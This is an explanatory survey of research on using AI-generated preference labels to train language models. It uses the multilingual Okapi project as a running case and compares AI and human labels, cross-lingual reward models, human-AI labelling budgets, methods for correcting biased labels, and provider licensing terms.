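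One possible reason AI labels matched human labels here but not in *AlpacaFarm* is that the human labels came from datasets published by OpenAI and Anthropic, so the people judging the final models were probably not the ones whose preferences had trained them. Lee and colleagues also took more care with the ranker than Okapi did. They had PaLM 2 write out its reasoning before choosing, showed it each pair in both orders, and used its probabilities instead of a single choice. With the best prompt for each task, its choices matched the human labels on 78.0% of summaries, 69.1% of helpful dialogues and 72.1% of harmless ones.

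Labels from a much weaker model worked surprisingly well. A small PaLM 2 model, the same size as the model being trained, matched the human labels on only 62.7% of summaries. Yet the model trained on its labels beat supervised fine-tuning 68% of the time, compared with 71% using the large model's labels. This may be because many of the small model's errors were close to random, and a reward model can average those out. Accuracy probably still matters, because in a separate test with two sets of AI labels, the set that agreed better with people produced the better model.

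In the newest of these comparisons, human and AI labels again gave similar results. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, relabelled Anthropic's human comparisons and trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. They then used a reward model to score the results. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 4.63 with human labels and 4.52 with GPT-4 labels.

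Labels from a tiny model with 125 million parameters did better than both, at 4.84, and they also beat human labels for training larger models of up to 13 billion parameters. The tiny model had first been trained on some of the human labels, so it was not a substitute for people. It may have learned what the labellers had in common and ignored some of their individual mistakes. When its label differed from a human's, its choice was judged the better response nearly half the time, although this judgment was also automatic. GPT-4 rated answers from models trained on the tiny model's labels about equal to answers from models trained on human labels.

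### Ranking answers or writing better ones

Ranking responses may be a poor use of a strong model, even if it ranks them accurately, when the same model could write better examples to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many projects fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4 to label preferences. The improvement after the second stage might come from GPT-4 being the better model rather than from any advantage of preference labels.

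The experiment used a fixed set of prompts and several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. One version of each model was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. A second version was trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers to all of the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each version's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

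Preference training often raised the win rate by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But models that only imitated GPT-4 did as well or better in every case. When both the example answers and the preferences came from GPT-4, the preferences added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

A simulation shows how copying a strong model's answers can improve a weaker model more than training it on comparisons of its own answers, even though the strong model's answers aren't perfect. The simulation ranks 100 possible answers from worst (1) to best (100). The strong model usually writes answers ranked around 80, and the weaker model writes ones around 40. Even when the labels follow the true ranking, comparing pairs of the weaker model's answers mostly teaches it to prefer answers around 50 to ones around 30. Very good answers hardly ever appear in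 these pairs, so training can rarely reward them.

Using GPT-4 as both ranker and judge in the experiment with real models favours the models that imitate its answers, a weakness that Sharma and colleagues do not discuss. They argue that this setup should favour the models trained on GPT-4's preferences, but it probably favours the imitating models more, judging by Li and colleagues' results on preference leakage. Human judges might have found a smaller advantage for imitation, or none.

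Okapi is a good test case for this argument because its ranker was not much stronger than the model Okapi imitated. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, and the ranker was probably a GPT-3.5 model. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to text-davinci-003 only 52.9% of the time, and preferred GPT-4 to it 69.8% of the time, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both limited to short answers. If Sharma and colleagues are right, ChatGPT's rankings could add little to the Alpaca answers, and we should expect a small gain.

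Okapi's base models may also have limited the gain. Sharma and colleagues found that Llama 7B improved only modestly when they trained it on GPT-4's preferences. To test whether Llama's own poor responses were the cause, they trained it on preferences between responses from the stronger Mistral 7B. Llama's win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%, while Mistral still reached 68.5% when trained on preferences between Llama's responses. The base model seems to have mattered more than the responses in the data.

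*Okapi* could have tested supervised fine-tuning on better answers with little work. For each of the 42,000 ranked instructions, ChatGPT could have written a new answer in English and translated it once, instead of translating four weak responses and ranking them. The model with only supervised fine-tuning did imitate answers to these instructions, but *Okapi* generated those answers by Alpaca's method rather than by asking the strongest available model for its best answer.

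This argument does not apply to human labels, because people usually find comparing answers easier than writing them. For a language model, comparing answers can take more computation than writing one, because the model has to read every candidate first. Okapi replaced human rankers with ChatGPT but kept a division of labour designed around people's strengths.

### Preference training in 23 languages

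In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues at Cohere's research lab (2024) point out that several multilingual models with no preference training outperform Okapi's models. They suspect that Okapi's heavy use of translation is partly responsible, though the comparison can't prove this because the better models also had different base models and fine-tuning data. They then tried a different approach and got much better results.

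The researchers began with Aya 23 8B, a model already fine-tuned for 23 languages, and about 50,000 prompts. For each prompt in each language, they collected two responses. Cohere's multilingual Command R+ model wrote one directly in that language. Its mainly English Command model wrote the other in English, and the researchers machine-translated it. Cohere's reward model chose between the two and rejected the translated response 91% of the time.

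The model therefore learned from the labels, among other things, to avoid sounding like a translation. Command R+ may also have given better answers, so style may not have been the only difference. A model could hardly have learned this from Okapi's rankings, because ChatGPT translated every response into English before ranking it.

Dang and colleagues trained one set of models with DPO and another with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya. The table gives averages over 23 languages. The remaining comparisons were ties.

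| Training data | DPO: won / lost | Reinforcement learning: won / lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% / 40.6% | 46.4% / 38.9% |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8% / 39.1% | 54.4% / 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0% / 37.1% | 54.0% / 38.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2% / 39.0% | 53.4% / 37.0% |

Reinforcement learning on five languages produced nearly all of the improvement on these open-ended questions. The model also improved in the 18 languages left out of that training, winning 54.9% of comparisons and losing 35.5%. For summarisation, however, training on all 23 languages raised the win rate from 65.1% to 70.7%.

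More data did not always help. In the largest reinforcement learning run, quality fell sharply after half a pass through the prompts. Dang and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation caused the drop, because a reward model may have more exploitable errors in some languages than in others. The table shows results for the best version saved during each run.

No people judged these models. GPT-4 Turbo and Cohere's reward model chose the same response 87.3% of the time on a sample of similar pairs, so training a model with one prepared it well to be judged by the other. Some of the gain may reflect preferences the two share.

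These experiments are also a reason for caution about Okapi's benchmarks. Dang and colleagues tested their models on Okapi's translated version of MMLU, where the original Aya scored 48.2%, the DPO model 48.5% and the reinforcement learning model 48.0%. Training had almost no effect on these multiple-choice scores, even though it clearly changed which written answers GPT-4 preferred. Okapi's models may therefore have improved more as assistants than their MMLU scores suggest, and their higher ARC scores don't show that they wrote better answers.

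### Reusing an English reward model

Okapi trained 40 separate reward models. Several later experiments suggest that a reward model trained in English would have worked for many of the languages.

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them to improve models that answer in another. They tested summaries in six languages and dialogue in three. For the best combinations, people preferred the improved responses to the fine-tuned model's more than 70% of the time. Judgments in English usually worked well.

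Wu and colleagues also machine-translated the human-labelled data and trained a reward model in the target language. With another language model as the judge, the translated data gave an average win rate of 57.5% over 30 language pairs, and the untranslated reward model gave 58.8%. A reward model from a different language sometimes beat one trained on human judgments in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to overvalue certain words in its own language, which a model writing in another language rarely uses. This would explain the pattern, but their evidence for it is weak.

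In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with newer models. They trained small reward models on either 86,000 English preference pairs or a machine translation of them. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better response in the target language.

| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, translated data | Llama 3.2 3B, English data | Qwen2.5 3B, translated data | Qwen2.5 3B, English data |
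| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

Reward models trained on English data had the higher average in every row, but the Llama one did poorly on ordinary chat in Chinese. It was right only 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the one trained on translated data reached 68.7%. The English-trained model still had the higher average because it was far better on reasoning questions. For a project that wants a pleasant Chinese chatbot, the chat result matters more. When Hong and colleagues used the choices of the Qwen-based or Llama-based reward models to train a larger model, the choices of the English-trained models gave better results in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied in Chinese.

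Both studies compare English data with machine translations of it, so neither shows that English beats preferences collected from speakers of the language. Okapi's rankings fall somewhere in between, because its reward models were trained on original Telugu or Danish responses, but ChatGPT ranked English translations of them. The labels therefore contained little that was specific to the language. A single reward model trained on 42,000 English rankings might have learned much the same preferences without the other million. But it would have needed a base model that handles all the languages well, and nobody has tested whether BLOOM or the first LLaMA was good enough.

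Good results in English don't guarantee good results in other languages. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 reward models on an English benchmark and on translations of it into 23 languages. Language models prompted to act as judges scored an average of 3% lower outside English. Reward models that output a score, like Okapi's, and models trained with DPO both scored more than 8% lower. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language listed, while the accuracy of a scoring model based on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish.

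A ranker may therefore perform well in a language even if the reward model trained on its labels does not. This is a reason to include at least some rankings in the target language, even if most are in English. It is not conclusive, because Wu and colleagues found almost no relation between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and its usefulness in training. Their Vietnamese reward model was hardly more accurate in Vietnamese than a baseline that always gives the most common verdict, but it still helped train better models.

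Newer multilingual reward models often write out their reasoning before they judge. *mR3* (2025) presents a family of such models and compares them with others, including M-Prometheus and a multilingual version of Nvidia's Nemotron. Its tests include translated English preferences and, unlike *M-REWARDBENCH*, questions about local culture in 44 languages.

There is the least evidence for reusing English reward models in low-resource languages, where it would save the most work. The training experiments by Wu, Hong, Dang and their colleagues include none of Okapi's seven low-resource languages, and neither does *M-REWARDBENCH*. No one has yet compared an English reward model with one trained on rankings in Kannada or Nepali.

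## Dividing the labelling between people and a model

A cheap model could now rank all of Okapi's responses again for less than $1,000, while hiring people to do it would cost at least $100,000. A team with a budget in between can get AI labels for every comparison and human labels for some of them. The team then has to decide which comparisons to give to people and how to use their labels.

### What Okapi's rankings would cost now

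Published prices for human labels vary widely. Lambert puts the cost at a dollar or more per label, sometimes more than ten dollars. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put it at $0.10 to $0.70 in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Their labellers at Skywork AI spent ten seconds to five minutes on each comparison, and a team of fewer than 20 completed 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week.

At Skywork's prices, one comparison for each of Okapi's 1.09 million sets would cost between $109,000 and $764,000, and a team the size of Skywork's would need at least seven years. Each set would get only one of the six labels that a full ranking gives. Over 95% of Skywork's comparisons were in English, so its prices don't reflect the difficulty of finding people who read Kannada.

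Model providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. For batch jobs, which can wait, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's standard prices are twice as high, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the model as designed for high-volume work where cost matters. Batch prices for the much stronger GPT-6 Astra are $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

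The estimate below assumes that the instruction and four responses in a set total 500 tokens, and that their English translation is the same length. It allows 100 tokens for the translation prompt, 150 for the ranking prompt and 40 for the ranks. The second turn's input includes the whole first turn, so the model reads 1,850 tokens per set and writes 540.

| Method, for 1,092,000 sets at batch prices | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
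| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank the original responses in one turn | $100 | $4,600 |
| Translate, then rank | $560 | $24,800 |
| Translate, then rank, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per set | $1,200 | $52,100 |

Translation accounts for most of the cost of translate-then-rank. The real figures would be higher for languages such as Telugu, whose text usually takes more tokens than English.

If a project has $50,000 and uses Luna to translate and rank everything, the remaining money would buy about 99,000 human comparisons at $0.50 each, or 3,800 per language. At $10 each, it would buy about 190 per language. Even 190 is enough for a useful check of the ranker, but neither number is nearly enough to replace it.

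### Sending some comparisons to people

One option is routing, which means sending a comparison to a person only when a human label seems worth the cost. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels, then choose the mix with the best predicted performance. They aim to send people the comparisons where a human label would most improve the reward model, which are not always the ones the AI is most likely to get wrong.

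Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a simpler rule. A small model labels every comparison with the probability p that a particular user would prefer response A. Three larger models make their own predictions, and μ is their average. The estimated error of the small model's label is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

| Small model's probability for A | Average of the larger models | Estimated error |
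| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.49 |

The third comparison goes to a person first, because the small model is confident and the others disagree. A router that used only the small model's uncertainty would send the second one first.

With human labels for 20% of comparisons, this rule recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement expected from having people label all of them. Routing by the small model's uncertainty recovered 40% to 49%. The full improvement was probably only a few points on a 100-point scale of how well the trained model predicts users' preferences. The users were simulated, and their preferences came from an existing synthetic dataset.

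Ding and colleagues asked 13 people to rank the trained models' written answers for 96 selected cases. The model with 20% human labels had an average rank of 2.30 out of four, almost the same as the fully labelled model's 2.31. The model with random routing averaged 2.75. However, the fully labelled model came first in 38% of rankings, compared with 27% for the model with 20% human labels.

Models share many of their mistakes, which weakens this kind of router. If all four models give a padded answer a 90% chance of winning, the estimated error is only 0.09, and a person may never see the comparison. A project should therefore also send people a random sample of comparisons, including some on which the models agree.

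Routing has done worse in a large test with real people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect router would have been right 78.0% of the time.

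The real routers gained nothing on average. Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, using signals such as the model's stated confidence and how often it repeated the same answer. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time. The test questions had correct answers and were chosen partly because models found them hard, so routing may work better for ordinary preference labels.

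When people saw three candidate answers from the AI model Sonnet before answering, their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the suggestions helped when Sonnet was right. People who see the ranker's choice first are therefore less useful for finding its mistakes, so a project that wants an independent check should hide that choice until they have answered.

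A project can also save human labels by choosing pairs more carefully. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulates estimating the quality of 100 items from pairwise comparisons. Its best method pairs items that seem about equally likely to win, since the result of a lopsided comparison adds little information. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform this method, which used fewer than 2,500 on average. Okapi would save much less, because it has only four responses and six possible pairs for each instruction.

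The budget also has to cover different groups of people. Ding and colleagues prove that spending human labels to raise average accuracy can leave one group badly served, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's needs. Their method lets the developer give a group more weight. In a simulation, doubling the weight of a tenth of the users gave that group more than a third of the human labels and raised its label-quality score by nine to ten points, but made results somewhat worse for everyone else. In a project like Okapi, the groups could be languages, with extra weight for those the ranker handles worst.

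Labellers could also choose between AI labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) works out what to collect when a budget can pay for both correct labels and cheaper judgments of which of two AI labels is closer to the truth. For example, if two models rank the same Nepali responses differently, a Nepali speaker could choose the better ranking instead of making a new one.

### Using human labels to guide the ranker

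*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to improve an AI's labels on other comparisons. Skywork started with 40 million preference pairs, most of them written by language models, from more than 40 public sources, and tried to find and fix the bad labels.

In the first stage, language models describe the kind of task, how controversial the choice is and what a good answer should contain for each pair of responses. People check some of these descriptions and make the final decision about which response is better. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code.

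Skywork then repeats these steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
2. For each human-labelled pair, find similar pairs that still need labels. The number is eight if the reward model chose wrongly. If it chose correctly with probability p, the number is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Each model votes more than once, and the order of the responses is random.

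Step 2 finds four similar pairs if the reward model gave the right answer a 60% chance, and one if it gave it a 90% chance. New labels therefore go mostly to the kinds of comparison the reward model handles badly.

The second stage needs no further human labels. Skywork trains another reward model only on human-checked data, then uses it with the first reward model and the language models to decide which remaining pairs to keep. This left 26 million pairs. The best reward model trained on them has eight billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

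Without human labels, the same kind of filtering helped much less. After eight rounds on an early version of the data, the average benchmark score was 74.2 with AI labels and the reward model alone, and 79.0 with human guidance. Reversing the rejected labels, instead of discarding those pairs, raised the score with human guidance to 83.0 but made almost no difference without it.

The people who made the human labels used search engines and language models to research their choices. In a separate experiment that started from a score of 71.0, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when people also saw the AI-written descriptions, and to 3.2 when they followed the full procedure with search engines and language models. This suggests that a project may do better with fewer, well-researched labels than with many quick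 ones.

The study by Liu and colleagues also complicates the comparison between people and models, since much of the value came from people using models well. They report that language models guided by human examples matched the human-checked labels on 93% of objective comparisons, while people without AI tools matched only 81%. But people using AI tools had produced those labels, which gave the guided models an advantage. The procedure also tells labellers what a good answer should contain, and they acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences.

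Liu and colleagues give an example budget of $50,000, with human labels at $0.50 each, AI labels guided by human examples at $0.05 each and second-stage filtering at $0.01 per pair. They suggest 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels and several million filtered pairs, but the first two already cost $50,000, which leaves no money for filtering. One split that fits the budget is 50,000 human labels for $25,000, 250,000 guided AI labels for $12,500 and 1.25 million filtered pairs for $12,500.

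Open projects have moved far from relying on one version of ChatGPT. Skywork, for example, began with GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models as rankers. For harder comparisons in the final stage, it added Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, all with web search, as well as GPT-4.1, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. It also replaced its smaller general-purpose models with larger open ones, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Smaller projects still often use a single ranker. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for their translation model, and Katkuri and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna for their robot arm.

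### Measuring the ranker's error and subtracting it

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, leave the AI's labels unchanged and correct for their average error during training. The method needs a small set of comparisons labelled by both people and the AI.

Suppose an AI ranker labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the longer answer in 62% of them. On another 500 pairs, both the ranker and people choose. The ranker prefers the longer answer in 61% of these pairs and people in 55%, so the ranker's figure is six points too high. Subtracting this error from the large set gives

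62% − (61% − 55%) = 56%.

If length were the only difference between the answers, a reward model trained on the AI's labels would score the longer answer ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, higher. With the corrected figure, the score gap would be 0.24.

The correction doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. It also works only on errors that the human labels reveal, so a preference that people and the ranker share, such as a liking for confident answers, will remain.

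To correct the training itself, Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores each response by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to those scores. The corrected loss is

L = mean of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs − mean of w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the pairs with both labels,

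where ℓ is the DPO loss for one pair. The weight w is 1 if the same model wrote the responses in both sets. The same subtraction would work for the pairwise loss of a reward model like Okapi's.

If the person and the AI chose the same response, the part in brackets is zero. If they disagree and the model scores the AI's choice higher by d, the two losses, −ln σ(d) and −ln σ(−d), differ by d, so the correction adds w × d to the total before averaging. Training can reduce this amount by lowering the score of the AI's choice relative to the person's.

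This also shows why too few human labels are a problem. An ordinary loss can't fall below zero, but w × d can keep falling as long as the model pushes the two scores apart. With only a few disagreements, a large model could memorise those pairs and learn little about people's preferences. Xia and colleagues' proofs avoid this by assuming limits on the scores and on how flexible the model is.

Adding the AI's labels can make even the simple percentage less precise. With 500 human labels, the 55% figure from people alone has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If people and the ranker disagree on 10% of the 500 pairs, the corrected figure of 56% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the AI's labels help. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error rises to about 2.5 points, and the project would have done better without the AI. The two methods are equally precise at about 24% disagreement,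 which is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other. Subtracting only part of the difference can help when disagreement is high.

The correction can also fail when the human labels are for very different responses. A project might use existing human comparisons of another model's responses, with the weight w adjusting for the difference. If the project's own model is five times as likely as the other model to write each of two responses, that pair gets a weight of 25. A few such pairs can dominate the correction, and a single wrong label among them distorts it badly. If the human set contains no examples of a common error, such as answering a Hindi question in English, no weight can supply the missing information. For Okapi, the safest approach would be to have people label a random sample of its own responses in each language.

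Xia and colleagues tested the method with AI labels that they had deliberately biased towards the first response, the longer one or the one most familiar to the judge. About 20% of the labels were clean. The table shows how often each trained model's text beat a comparison text, which differed by task.

| Task and bias | Biased and clean labels mixed | With the correction | All labels clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
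| Positive film reviews, position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, familiarity | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction recovered between 29% and 55% of the difference between mixed and clean labels. However, the clean labels came from a sentiment model for the film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks, not directly from people. The same models judged the results. When GPT-6 Luna judged the summaries and dialogue instead, the gains were 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue.

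With clean labels for only 5% of the summaries, the gain was 2.4 points according to Haiku and 0.4 according to Luna, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The main results also don't include a model trained on the clean labels alone. The biased judges agreed with the clean labels only 63% to 67% of the time, so it would be useful to know whether their labels added anything.

### Models that change and terms that restrict

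A project that uses a hosted model depends on a company that can update or withdraw the model. Even when a paper names the exact version, as Devine's does, nobody can repeat the rankings once the company stops offering that version. Skywork changed rankers during its project, so rerunning any one of them would not reproduce the project's labels.

An unnoticed change in the ranker can also make the correction wrong. Suppose the ranker chose the longer answer in 62% of the 10,000 pairs, then changed before labelling the other 500. If the new version chooses the longer answer in 58% of those, the measured error is three points instead of six, and the corrected figure is 59% instead of 56%. The same version therefore needs to label both sets, preferably at the same time.

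A model with downloadable weights avoids most of these problems, because a project can keep a copy. With a hosted model, the project should at least save the prompts, the order of the responses, the settings, the date and every reply. Other researchers can then check the labels even if they can't reproduce them. A set of human labels also lets the project test a replacement model before switching.

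Providers' terms may also limit what a project can do with its rankings. When the Okapi team collected its data in 2023, OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Such a rule can apply even if ChatGPT wrote none of the responses, because its rankings are also output. A company that plans to sell its model should check the provider's current terms before paying for rankings, or choose an open model whose licence allows this use.

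The *Okapi* dataset's own licence also limits the data to non-commercial use, and the team says that nobody should use models trained on it outside research. A company that wants a commercial reward model in Okapi's languages would therefore need to find other data or make its own rankings.
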